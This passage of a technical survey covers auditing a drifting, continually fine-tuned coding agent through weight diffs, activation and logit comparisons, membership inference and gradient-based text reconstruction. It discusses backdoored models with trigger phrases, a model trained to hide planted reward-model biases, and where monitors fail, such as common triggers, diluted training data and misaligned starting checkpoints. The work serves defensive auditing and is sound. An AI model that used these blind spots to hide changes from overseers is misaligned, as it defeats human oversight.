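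The classifier recognised a dataset much more easily if it had already been trained on other adapters from that dataset. Its accuracy was then between 98% and 100%, even when most of the adapters had been trained on largely different samples of the dataset. CodeBot's operator could therefore test a suspicion by simulating sessions with security professionals and with impatient developers, training an adapter on each, and comparing both with the real change. But both groups write in English about code, and Rane expects such fine distinctions to be harder than telling medicine from mathematics.

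The real change would probably mix both groups as well. Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025), in *Delta Activations*, offer some evidence on mixtures. They give the original and fine-tuned models the same N generic prompts, and average the difference in their internal states:

v = (1/N) Σ [h(xᵢ; θ(T)) − h(xᵢ; θ(0))]

Here h is the last layer's activation at the end of prompt xᵢ. Five prompts were enough. Models fine-tuned on the same subject had similar values of v. On average, v scored 0.61 on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how cleanly models group by subject, while the raw adapter weights scored −0.04. The score for v fell to 0.38 when the models within a group were trained with different learning rates, which set the size of each training step.

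When Xu and colleagues trained a model on two subjects, its v was closer to the sum of the two subjects' separate values than to either one, but sometimes only slightly. For a model trained on mathematics and code, the similarity was 0.73 to the sum, 0.70 to mathematics alone and 0.27 to code alone. An auditor could easily identify the mathematics and miss the code.

Comparison models can be made with little data. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned models on just 20 examples of a subject, and v matched them to the right group in 13 of 15 cases. An overseer who can write 20 realistic examples of a suspected cause could try the same, although the groups in this experiment were as different as law and coding.

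### Membership, proportions and size

Users may keep copies of their conversations even if the operator doesn't. An auditor with such a copy can ask whether the agent trained on it, a task known as membership inference. The basic clue is that models tend to predict their training data unusually well. Some texts are easy for any model to predict, however, so *LoRA-Leak* (2025), which collects fifteen membership tests for adapters, strengthens several of them by using the original model for comparison. The simplest comparison of this kind is

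m(x) = ℓ(x; θ(0)) − ℓ(x; θ(T))

A large value means fine-tuning made x much easier for the model to predict, which suggests it learned from x or from something very similar. However, Rane notes that membership tests on large language models often do barely better than chance.

Weak evidence becomes more useful when it is combined across many records. Suppose records from the training data score 0.1 standard deviations higher on average than other records. One record's score is then almost no evidence that it was in the training data, but the average of 400 independent records would be higher by 0.1 × √400 = 2 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. A customer with months of saved sessions could therefore learn more than a user with one disputed message. The auditor would also need similar sessions that the agent never learned from, as a baseline.

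An auditor can also estimate what the training data were like overall. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) tests this on models fine-tuned on medical chat data, inferring properties such as the patients' demographics and how common a disease was. One method prompts the model to generate text, which may reflect the proportions in the training data. Another trains "shadow" models on data with known proportions to learn how the proportions affect word frequencies in a model's output.

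This may suit CodeBot better than a search for individual sessions. Its operator could train several copies on simulated feedback, with 10%, 30% or 50% of users claiming to work in security, and see which copy most resembles the real agent. The estimate would be only as accurate as the simulation, and the operator would have to think of the right property to test.

A weight change can also reveal the size of the training set. Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, fine-tuned image generators on different numbers of images and found that smaller sets produced larger weight changes, probably because the models overfitted them. For each layer, they measured the strength of the change along its main directions and found the most similar layer among models with known dataset sizes. They then chose the size that the most layers matched. This was right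 69% of the time for sets of one to six images, and 92% of the time when the possible sizes were 1, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000. Adding mirror images to the training data cut accuracy on medium-sized sets from 86% to 60%.

The method is unlikely to work on an agent that uses each experience once. Salama and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed, so a model with fewer images was trained on each one more times. For an agent that learns continuously, more experiences mean more steps, and the relationship between dataset size and weight change could even be reversed.

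### Reconstructing a single update

*Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (Gao, Garg and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical model that reveals the sum of all its training records. If the operator deletes one record, subtracting the new sum from the old one gives that record exactly. The paper also reports recovering whole deleted sentences from simple language models that predict each word from the one or two before it. Subtracting the sums also recovers an added record, but if the operator adds two at once, it gives only their total.

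Even without checkpoints, old test results may help recover the training data. In *Updates-Leak*, Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) used only a classifier's answers to 100 fixed inputs before and after an update. They built their own copy of the classifier, made 10,000 updated versions of it, each from known data, and trained another network to infer the data from the change in the answers.

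When the update used a single image from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Salem and colleagues' method identified the image's class with 96% accuracy. Its reconstructions had about half the error of a random picture from the right class. When the update used 100 images, the method identified the most common class only 29% of the time, about three times as often as guessing would. The reconstructed images were blurry and only about 20% better than representative pictures from the attacker's own collection. Salem and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had similar data and knew how many images were in the update. When they trained the method on updates of 10 images and tested it on updates of 100, its performance dropped sharply.

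An auditor with the weights can do much better. If an update is a plain gradient step of size η, the gradient is

g = (θ(t) − θ(t+1)) / η

Many optimisers, including the popular Adam, also rescale the gradient using running averages, which the auditor would then need as well.

*DAGER* (2024) presents a way to recover exact text from a language model's gradient. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of d numbers called an embedding. For a layer with inputs X, weights W and outputs Y = XW, the gradient is

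∂ℓ/∂W = Xᵀ ∂ℓ/∂Y

so every column of the gradient is a weighted sum of the embeddings in X. If the training text has fewer than d tokens, such sums fill only part of the d-dimensional space. The embeddings of the text's own tokens lie in that part, and any other token's embedding almost certainly lies outside it. An auditor can therefore try every token in the vocabulary at every position and keep those that fit. The same check on the next layer shows which tokens belong in the same text.

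Words are easier to recover than pixels because there is a finite list of possible words to try. *DAGER* reports almost perfect recovery of batches of up to 128 texts.

### What happens when examples accumulate

Updates can easily break the requirement of fewer than d tokens. An update based on 16 coding sessions of 2,000 tokens each involves 32,000 tokens, while d is typically a few thousand. The limit is much tighter for adapters. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) reports that the method in *DAGER* works on a LoRA adapter only if the total number of tokens does not exceed the adapter's rank. At rank 16, the limit is 16 tokens, or about one short sentence. *MineGrad* gets past this limit by tampering with the model before training begins, which does not help someone investigating a change afterwards.

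*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) measured how text recovery from a full gradient declines as more texts contribute to the gradient. The tests used film reviews and GPT-J-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, and scored the overlap between recovered and real text out of 100. The method from *DAGER* scored 94 for one review, 58 for four, 39 for eight and 32 for sixteen.

Li and Li's own method scored 76 for sixteen examples. It narrows down the possible tokens, combines them into candidate sentences, and searches for a small set of those whose gradients add up to the observed one. This resembles SELECT, but far fewer examples contribute to the gradient, so the auditor has a much better chance of finding the right combination.

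The errors could mislead an investigation. As more reviews contributed to the gradient, the older method often merged reviews with similar openings into fluent text that nobody had written. An auditor who recovered a damning message from a batch of CodeBot sessions might be reading one user's request joined to another user's complaint.

Training data can sometimes be recovered even when the weight change comes from several training steps. Li and Li trained GPT-2 for up to 20 passes over a set of film reviews and gave their method only the total change. Overlap scores stayed above 90, but the learning rates were low, so the gradients may have changed little during training. Small random errors reduced recovery more. When Li and Li added noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ to the gradient of a single review, the score for matching pairs of words was 73, and at 5 × 10⁻⁴ it was 2.

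Ordinary rounding could cause errors of this size. A weight of about 0.02 stored in 32 bits is accurate to within about 10⁻⁹. Dividing by a step size η of 10⁻⁴ turns this into a gradient error of up to 10⁻⁵, which is tolerable. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the same weight is accurate only to within about 6 × 10⁻⁵, and the gradient error can reach 0.6. A checkpoint saved in that format would probably be useless for recovering text this way, even if the operator saved one after every update.

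CodeBot's six-month weight diff combines thousands of updates, and none of these studies recovered exact text from a comparable diff. The table lists what an auditor would need for each kind of recovery and how well each kind has worked so far.

| What the auditor wants | What the auditor needs | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| The exact record | Precise weights from just before and just after a small update | Near-perfect in *DAGER* if the tokens number fewer than d. With 16 film reviews, overlap was 32 out of 100 for that method and 76 for Li and Li. |
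| Membership of a known record | A copy of the record and, ideally, the starting weights | Often close to chance for one record. Many records together give stronger evidence. |
| The topic | Comparison adapters trained on known subjects | Rane identified one of five broad subjects 61% to 64% of the time from activations or replies, and 42% from weights. |
| The proportions of different kinds of data | Comparison models and a property to test | Huang and colleagues succeeded with medical chat data. |
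| The size of the dataset | Comparison adapters trained in the same way | Salama and colleagues were right 69% to 92% of the time for image generators, with a fixed number of training steps. |
| A functional equivalent | The weights before and after, and a large collection of text | Morris and colleagues reached 80% accuracy on AG News, against 88% with the real data. The texts need not resemble the real source. |

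## Finding which parts of the network changed

Even if CodeBot's operator can't recover any training data from the weight diff, the diff may show what the change does. Individual weights reveal very little. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that 200 steps of reinforcement learning on a 14-billion-parameter model produced a total change about 0.001% the size of the weights, with no weight moving by more than 1% of its matrix's standard deviation. Model diffing methods, which compare two versions of a model to find what changed, therefore look for patterns across many weights.

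### The main directions of a weight change

A weight matrix W turns a list of incoming activations a into the outputs Wa. If training changes the matrix by ΔW, the outputs for the same input change by ΔWa. Singular value decomposition breaks ΔW into simple pieces:

ΔW = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each piece responds to one input direction, vᵢ, and pushes the output in one direction, uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions.

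Suppose ΔW has the rows (3, −0.8) and (4, 0.6). It has two pieces:

- σ₁ = 5, u₁ = (0.6, 0.8), v₁ = (1, 0)
- σ₂ = 1, u₂ = (−0.8, 0.6), v₂ = (0, 1)

The first piece multiplies out to a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 0), the second to one with rows (0, −0.8) and (0, 0.6), and their sum is ΔW. An input of (1, 0) changes the output by (3, 4), which has length 5, while an input of (0, 1) changes it by (−0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. An auditor who looked only at the first piece would see 25/26, or about 96%, of the squared size of the change.

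Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) explain in *Watch the Weights* why a new behaviour might appear as one strong piece. A training step on input a changes the matrix by −ηgaᵀ, where η is the step size and g is the gradient at the output. If many steps use the same input, the changes add up to a single piece, with v parallel to a. Training a model to obey a secret trigger phrase comes close to this because many examples contain the same phrase.

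### Flagging inputs that align with the change

Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer. As the changed model handles ordinary traffic, their method measures how closely its activations align with each direction and records the lowest and highest values. It flags any input whose value falls outside this range, then widens the range to include that value.

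False alarms become rarer as more inputs arrive. The latest of n normal inputs has a 2/n chance of setting a new low or high along any one direction, so with t directions the chance that it triggers a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 100,000 inputs, that is 2%.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on two kinds of models. Some had planted backdoors that made them stop refusing requests when a trigger appeared. Others had been trained to forget a subject, and the method had to flag questions about that subject.

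| Model | Target inputs flagged | Normal inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, eight of nine set-ups | 93% to 100% | 0.2% to 0.7% |
| Backdoored, LoRA with several triggers | 67% | 0.2% |
| Trained to forget Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
| Trained to forget hazardous biology and hacking | 36% | 0.7% |
| Trained to block harmful content | 95% | 0.9% |

Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 67% to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations. When they trained a similar model with rarer triggers, the method flagged 53% of prompts before the model replied, up from 27%. By the end of the reply it had flagged only 70%, so the common trigger words explain only part of the failure.

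Even so, common triggers would be a serious problem for CodeBot. It regularly gets requests from people who claim to work in security, so the method would learn to treat those requests as normal. In the forgetting tests, Zhong and Raghunathan avoided this by removing the forgotten subject from the normal traffic. CodeBot's operator could likewise remove requests that mention security work, but only after suspecting that such claims were a trigger.

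Ordinary fine-tuned models have no planted change to detect, so they have no comparable detection rates. Zhong and Raghunathan instead ran a million transcripts through three publicly released models and had another language model summarise the transcripts that aligned most and least with each direction. Twenty-six summaries for Qwen 2.5 7B mentioned emojis, compared with one for OLMo 7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emojis in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. All three models also had directions associated with writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

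OLMo's training data is public, so researchers could check the directions against it. Three directions were related to Midjourney, which appeared in only about 0.1% of the sampled examples, while none were related to political content, which appeared in 1.7% to 3.7%. The strongest directions can show what training did to a model, but they are a poor guide to what most of the training data contained.

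### What thousands of other updates do to the directions

A rough calculation suggests that random drift alone would not hide a consistent change. The calculation treats each update as one piece of equal strength in a d-by-d matrix. If N updates point in random directions and N is much larger than d, the strongest piece of their sum is only about 2√(N/d) times as strong as one update. With d = 4,096 and a million updates, that is about 31 times, so a few dozen updates that all point in the same direction would stand out.

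CodeBot's other updates are not random, however, because its users repeatedly teach it the same libraries and coding styles. Each of these could produce a strong direction in the weight changes, and a method that keeps only the 20 strongest directions per matrix would miss a change in refusals that ranked 21st.

Decomposition can also blend two changes. Suppose one habit turns the input (1, 0) into an output change of (1, 0), and another turns (0, 1) into (0.6, 0.8). Together they give a ΔW with rows (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8). Its strongest output direction is about (0.89, 0.45), halfway between the two habits, because the method only produces directions at right angles to each other and the habits' output directions are closer together than that. An auditor who interpreted that direction would describe a mixture of the two habits.

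Reinforcement learning may make the changed parts harder to find, since *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that its updates are full-rank and so can't be reduced to a few directions. *Learning to Foresee* (2026) is more reassuring. It found that reinforcement learning puts much of its update into weak directions, but that these recover little of the improvement in reasoning. The weak directions could still contain a small shift in refusals, which a reasoning test would barely detect.

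Repeated LoRA updates also complicate the search. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) trained models on six tasks in turn and found that LoRA accumulated "intruder dimensions", while full fine-tuning did not. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) defines these as strong directions in the tuned matrix that have little in common with any direction in the original. Shrinking them reduced forgetting, and their strength was not essential to the new task. After many adapter updates, some of the most noticeable directions may therefore reflect damage to old knowledge and have little to do with a new preference.

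### Locating changes without the original weights

An operator who has lost the starting weights can't compute ΔW. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom et al., 2026) offers a possible substitute called a metanetwork, a neural network that takes another network's weights as its input. Some rearrangements of a model's weights leave its outputs unchanged, such as swapping two units along with all their connections. The metanetwork therefore reads the model as a graph of units and connections, in which such rearrangements make no difference.

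Wolanowsky and colleagues trained 4,000 small language models on Shakespeare, then fine-tuned half of them on Wikipedia, using LoRA on a random selection of weight matrices. Their best metanetwork identified the fine-tuned models with 86% accuracy. An earlier graph method reached 84%, and networks that took the weights as a plain list scored 50%, no better than guessing.

The metanetwork also had to identify which weights fine-tuning had changed. The new method was right 95% of the time and the earlier graph method 90%. The networks that took plain lists as input scored 76%, the same as labeling every weight unchanged. In a separate test on even smaller models, the new method estimated how much of the training text came from each of three sources, with an average error of about 12 percentage points.

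These models had at most 5 million parameters, and all the fine-tuning used the same source, so the metanetwork may have learned to recognise that particular kind of change. An operator who still has the launch weights can find the altered matrices exactly by subtracting those weights from the current ones. If six months of updates have changed every matrix, the operator can't learn anything about CodeBot's preferences from a list of changed matrices.

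### Features that seem to exist in only one version

A crosscoder compares two models through their activations. It learns a dictionary of features, ideally one for each recognisable concept, and uses them to reconstruct both models' activations for the same input x:

h_old(x) ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) dⱼ,old

h_new(x) ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) dⱼ,new

The number fⱼ(x) measures how active feature j is, and it is the same for both models. Each model has its own direction for the feature, dⱼ,old in the old model and dⱼ,new in the new one. If dⱼ,old has shrunk to zero while dⱼ,new has not, the feature appears to be new.

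*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this appearance is often false. The original training method used an L1 penalty, which increased with the length of every direction in use. If a concept was weak in the old model, training could reduce the penalty by setting the concept's direction for that model to zero, which introduced only a small error. The crosscoder could also represent one shared concept as two features, each apparently unique to one model.

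To detect such cases, Minder and colleagues scaled each apparently new feature to best fit the old model's activations, then did the same for the new model. If the two scales are similar, the old model already had the feature. They also replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the most active features across a batch of inputs and doesn't penalise length directly. On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 apparently new features from the L1 method failed the scaling test, while most of those from BatchTopK passed.

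The corrected features also affected behaviour. Minder and colleagues ranked 3,176 BatchTopK features by how new they appeared and added them to the base model's activations. Near the start of a reply, the top half closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, compared with 6% for the bottom half. But even the full dictionary closed only 59% of the gap over whole replies. The method also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now responds to different inputs. This is a serious limitation for CodeBot, which could already refuse requests at launch and has since changed only in when it refuses.

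A crosscoder easily misses rare changes because it uses its limited number of active features on whatever is common. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reserves most of the dictionary for what differs between the models and trains that part to reconstruct the difference between their activations. It found all ten changes planted in a set of test models, while earlier crosscoders found four to six. When it compared two identical models, no feature stood out.

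Kassem and colleagues gave each test model one narrow change and inspected only the three top-ranked features. A drifting agent could have hundreds of real differences, and the harmful one might not be in the top three. Stage-wise methods may suit drift better. They train a dictionary on the original model, continue training it on the changed model, and measure how far each feature's direction has moved. An operator with several checkpoints could repeat this for each one to find roughly when a feature changed, which might help identify a cause.

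### Measuring movement along a chosen trait

CodeBot's operator may already suspect a particular change, such as growing sycophancy. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, measure a trait the auditor has chosen in advance. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the construction:

1. Write instructions that bring out the trait and opposite instructions that suppress it.
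2. Have the model answer the same questions under both.
3. Use a second model to discard answers that are incoherent or don't match the instructions.
4. Average the activations over each remaining set of answers, and subtract: v = h⁺ − h⁻.

The auditor then runs neutral prompts through the old and new models and measures how far the average activation h has moved along v:

s = (h_new − h_old) · v / ‖v‖

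*Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains that narrow training can change a whole trait because shifting the model along an existing direction may reduce the training error more easily than learning the narrow behaviour. In this way, the feedback CodeBot received might have made it more agreeable about everything, including incorrect code.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such movement predicts behaviour in four models fine-tuned on narrow datasets, some of which made the models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. A persona vector for "evil" missed 3.7% of dangerous checkpoints but raised false alarms on 25.5% of safe ones. Using seven traits together, including honesty and sycophancy, cut these rates to 1.8%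 and 2.0%. The seven-trait predictions also correlated at 0.91 with the decline in a separate safety score.

Trait vectors seem to keep working after a great deal of further training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from a model that had completed 0.22% of its initial training, and these still strengthened the intended traits when added to the finished chat model's activations. But the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of initial training. A vector with so little similarity to the current one would register less than a third of any movement along the current direction, and would also pick up unrelated movement. Most of the change in direction happened early, so updates after release may shift the vectors less, but *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) leaves open whether a map of a model's traits stays accurate after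 fine-tuning. CodeBot's operator could rebuild the vector in the current model and compare it with the one from launch.

### Whether a larger change is more harmful

The total size of a weight change is a poor measure of danger, and its size in each layer is a better one. When Nghiem and colleagues tried to identify dangerous checkpoints from the total size of the LoRA change, they missed 50.2% of them and wrongly flagged 16.7% of safe ones. Measuring the size separately for each layer reduced the misses to 17.1%.

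Distance along the main direction of trait movement worked better, but it could still be misleading. Two fine-tuned copies of Llama moved almost equally far along it, yet the one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4% of the time, while the one trained on subtly false advice did so 29% of the time.

In a more controlled test, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four models on either reckless or safety-conscious answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Training on the safe answers moved Llama's traits 72% as far as training on the reckless ones. Yet across all four models, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.5% after the safe training, compared with 7% to 26% after the reckless training.

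Distance becomes even less reliable over long training. During up to 626 steps of training on harmless instructions, an alarm based on distance alone wrongly flagged about 69% of checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues largely fixed this by calibrating the alarm on another long, harmless run and accounting for the number of steps. The recalibrated alarm caught every dangerous checkpoint in a long run on risky financial advice, and wrongly flagged at most 2.8% of harmless checkpoints for any model. CodeBot's operator would need a similar example of harmless drift to calibrate the alarm, and six months of frequent updates would involve far more than 626 steps.

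The starting checkpoint also matters. When Nghiem and colleagues began with already misaligned models, their monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint, and recalibrating it did not restore reliable detection. If CodeBot's oldest surviving checkpoint came from month three, after its refusals had begun to weaken, the operator could measure little change since then and wrongly conclude that the agent was safe.

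## Comparing the old and new model's activations and predictions

Persona vectors let CodeBot's operator measure only the traits that someone thought to list. An operator who doesn't suspect any particular change can instead give the launch model and the current model the same ordinary text, subtract one model's activations or predictions from the other's, and translate the difference into words. This compares what the weights compute, so the operator doesn't have to interpret the weights themselves.

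### Turning an average shift into words

Some of the researchers who corrected the crosscoder method later introduced a much simpler one, the Activation Difference Lens, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum et al., 2025). The auditor runs both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 passages of unrelated web text and records their activations at the middle layer. For each of the five positions, the auditor subtracts the old model's activations from the new model's and averages the differences across passages, which gives a vector δ̄. Delta Activations uses a similar average to group models by subject, while Minder and colleagues try to interpret the vector itself.

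The logit lens does this by treating δ̄ as if it had come from the network's last layer and listing the tokens the model would then predict. Patchscope usually gave better results. It uses a prompt that repeats words ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") and ends with a question mark. The auditor replaces the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of δ̄, and the model tends to continue the pattern by naming whatever that activation represents. For a model fine-tuned on false baking tips, the list included "Culinary" and "masterful".

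The auditor can also steer the new model by adding αδ̄ to its activations at every position while it writes, with α as large as possible while keeping the text coherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered baking model began explaining how to bake a cake, and a steered model fine-tuned on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks. In general, the steered text resembled the training data in subject and format.

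### What an auditing agent could work out

Minder and colleagues tested the lens on 33 models with planted changes, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained on harmful advice, six had been trained to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one had been trained to express a love of cats. An auditing agent based on GPT-5 received the token lists and a set of steered and unsteered replies. It could also send a few of its own prompts to both the old and new models. Another language model graded the agent's description of the change from 1 to 5. To earn a 2, the description only had to identify the broad objective, such as the topic of the false facts, while a 4 required specific details.

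| What the agent had | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lens results and five prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Lens results only | 82% | 24% |
| Conversation only, with 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The agents limited to conversation could also question the old model, but they did well only on the guessing-game models, whose replies openly discuss the game. Their poor results on the other models show that a change may be hard to detect from ordinary replies.

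Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, repeated the test on three of the harmful-advice models. Agents with the lens results averaged 3.55 without asking any questions, while agents limited to conversation averaged 1.80 after five questions. Two newer methods, which use a separately trained model to translate activations into sentences, averaged 3.18 and 2.67. The lower-scoring translator also failed on a version of its original model after very heavy further training on code. CodeBot's operator might have the same trouble with a translator after enough updates, but the lens doesn't use one.

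The model that loved cats had learned this preference from sequences of numbers that never mentioned animals. Patchscope listed "cat", "kitty" and "tiger", and the agent concluded that someone had fine-tuned the model on content about cats and pets. Its answer identified the preference correctly and got the top grade, because the rubric covered only the preference. But the answer was wrong about the cause, and an auditor who looked for cat-related training data would have found none.

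### Why uniform training data leaves a readable trace

Training a model on documents about cakes surprisingly affects how it processes the first five tokens of a random web page. Minder and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model overfits. If every training document is about cakes, the model can reduce its error by always leaning towards cakes, without learning when they are relevant.

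If training adds the same vector c to the activations whatever the text, averaging the difference between the new and old models' activations over many passages gives c. If training adds c only in situations that make up a fraction p of the passages, the average is pc. When p is one in a thousand, the shift would probably be too small to distinguish from everything else that changed.

To test the explanation, Minder and colleagues removed the lean and measured the effect on predictions. They replaced the part of each new activation that lies along δ̄ with the corresponding part of the old one:

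h̃ = P h_old + (I − P) h_new, where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ/‖δ̄‖²

For example, if δ̄ points along the first axis, the old activation is (2, 5) and the new one is (6, 7), then replacing the new activation's component along δ̄ with the old one's gives (2, 7). If δ̄ reflects overfitting, this replacement should make the new model worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents and better at predicting ordinary text.

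All three models tested, each trained on false facts, became clearly worse on the fine-tuning documents. The Qwen and Llama models also improved on ordinary text. The Gemma model got slightly worse on ordinary text, but about as much as after similar replacements along unrelated directions. So the explanation fits the Qwen and Llama models fully and the Gemma model in part.

### Mixing in other data hides the change

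If uniform data causes the trace, more varied data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues retrained three small models on 40,000 documents containing false facts, mixed with different amounts of web text. Even one web passage for every ten documents reduced the trace considerably. With equal amounts of web text and false documents, no agent averaged a grade above 2 on any of the models. The Llama model also learned the false facts less well when web text was added. This effect was much smaller in the other two models, where the change remained largely in place but became much harder to find.

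The result at equal amounts applies only to false facts. When the team mixed ordinary chat data into the training of the harmful-advice models, the models remained misaligned and the trace weakened, but agents with the lens still outscored the best agents that used only conversation.

The lens revealed even less about broad training. When the team compared three models before and after the general training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, the lens results contained little or nothing they could link to it. The results for three vision-language models adapted to medical, food or satellite images fell in between. The traces of training were faint, but an agent given only the lens results described the training better than an agent that had no lens results but could send the models 50 prompts. The lens agent did worse when it could also send five prompts. It often noticed the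 right subject in the lens results and then lost track of it while questioning the models.

This is a problem for testing audit methods on planted changes in general. Researchers usually plant a change by training on thousands of similar examples, which also makes it artificially easy to find. The 91% therefore partly reflects how the changes were planted, and the same may be true of other methods' results on narrow planted changes, including Delta-Crosscoder's ten out of ten. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data into the training set as possible without losing the intended change.

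A method can also pass a test on planted changes by detecting something other than the planted change. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained control models on the same prompts as their backdoored models, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Some apparent detections also appeared in the controls, so the methods had found signs of fine-tuning and not of the backdoor. If words about refusals dominated CodeBot's results, its operator would need a similar control to tell whether CodeBot had become more compliant or had just seen many conversations about refusals.

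### Comparing predictions token by token

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, skip the activations and compare the two models' predictions. Before a language model produces a token, it gives every token v in its vocabulary a score called a logit, written here as zᵛ. For a text x, the logit difference is

Δᵛ(x) = zᵛ_new(x) − zᵛ_old(x)

Raising a token's logit by Δ multiplies its odds by e^Δ relative to any token whose logit stays the same. In a model trained on false baking tips, the logit of "cake" rose in 29,862 of 30,000 unrelated contexts, by 2.94 on average, which corresponds to a factor of about 19. If "cake" had a probability of one in a million before training, that increase would raise it to roughly one in 50,000, and someone reading the model's replies would be unlikely to notice.

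Diff Mining looks for tokens whose logits are consistently higher in the new model than in the old one. For each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 texts, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, and counts how often each token made the list. Counting works better than averaging the rises, which gave noisy or empty results when Kocher and colleagues tried it. For example, if one token's logit rises by 10 in one context and by 0 in nine others, while a second token's rises by 0.9 in all ten, the first has the higher average, 1 against 0.9. But if only the largest rise in each context counts, the second token is counted nine times and the first once.

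An auditor can also use Δ to provoke the new behaviour. Logit difference amplification, which Aranguri and McGrath introduced in 2025, exaggerates the change by generating text from

z_new + αΔ

so that behaviour too rare to show up in normal testing appears more often. Kocher and colleagues point out that the α needed may be so large that the text falls apart. Say the most likely token has a logit of 0 in both models, and a revealing token has risen from −10 to −7. The revealing token catches up when α reaches 7/3. But if an irrelevant token has risen from −12 to −8, it catches up when α is only 2, and the model starts to write nonsense first. Diff Mining generates no text, so it can pick up the revealing token without pushing it to the top.

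### Separating several changes

A single ranked list jumbles together everything the model has learned. To sort it into topics, Kocher and colleagues build a table M with a row for each context and a column for each token, fill in the largest positive logit differences, and set the rest to zero. Non-negative matrix factorization then looks for two smaller tables, with no negative entries, whose product is close to M:

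M ≈ WH

Each row of H is a topic, a group of tokens that rise together, and W gives the strength of each topic in each context. Suppose the table's columns are "cake", "oven" and "script", and three contexts give the rows (4, 2, 0), (0, 0, 3) and (2, 1, 3). A baking topic, (2, 1, 0), and a coding topic, (0, 0, 3), reproduce the table exactly. The first context is twice the baking topic, the second is the coding topic, and the third is the sum of the two.

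Unlike singular value decomposition, this method doesn't force the pieces to be at right angles, so it is less likely to blend two related habits. But it needs contexts in which the habits vary separately. If "cake" and "script" always rose in the same proportion, no factorization could show that they came from different lessons.

Kocher and colleagues tried the method on a model that had learned false facts about both baking and comments in computer code, and asked for five topics. One consisted of baking words in English and Chinese, and another mostly of coding words with a stray "Cake". A third was almost entirely in capitals, like the headings of the synthetic training documents, and the other two grouped word endings and patterns of spacing and capitalisation. An auditor who didn't know what the model had learned would have had to work out that only the baking and coding topics mattered.

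### Finding hidden biases in a larger model

Diff Mining also worked better than the Activation Difference Lens when the false documents used for training were diluted with web text. Kocher and colleagues tested ratios from no web text to twice as much web text as false documents. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and agents given its results scored higher. The evidence is narrow, though, because every model tested was a version of one small Qwen model trained on the same false baking tips. The lens also used its logit-lens readout, which is usually weaker than Patchscope.

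A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 planted biases. Training had first taught the model false claims about what reward models prefer (reward models score other models' outputs during training), then taught it to conceal them. In the original auditing contest with a model of this kind, some human teams failed even after tens of hours. One pass of Diff Mining over ordinary web text produced tokens related to at least a third of the biases.

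The tokens related to a bias identify its subject, but an auditor without the list of biases couldn't tell from them whether the model was for or against that subject, or what it would do. "Kotlin", the name of a programming language, was among the 100 tokens that rose most in 14.9% of contexts, and the bias behind it was that reward models penalise a particular feature of Kotlin code. "Chocolate" was among them in 12.5%, and the bias was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate even when it doesn't belong. "Math" matched a bias towards telling users that mathematics can be difficult, which would be hard to guess from the token alone. Lower on the list, the uninformative tokens "for" and "to" appeared in 7% to 8% of contexts, about as often as several tokens that were related to a bias.

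If "malware" appeared near the top of such a list for CodeBot, that would be a reason to test its refusals again. The result would be equally consistent with CodeBot refusing more often or less often.

The choice of text also affected which words appeared. Multilingual text produced colour words, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems produced "odds", which matched a bias about expressing probabilities.

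### What this means for slow drift

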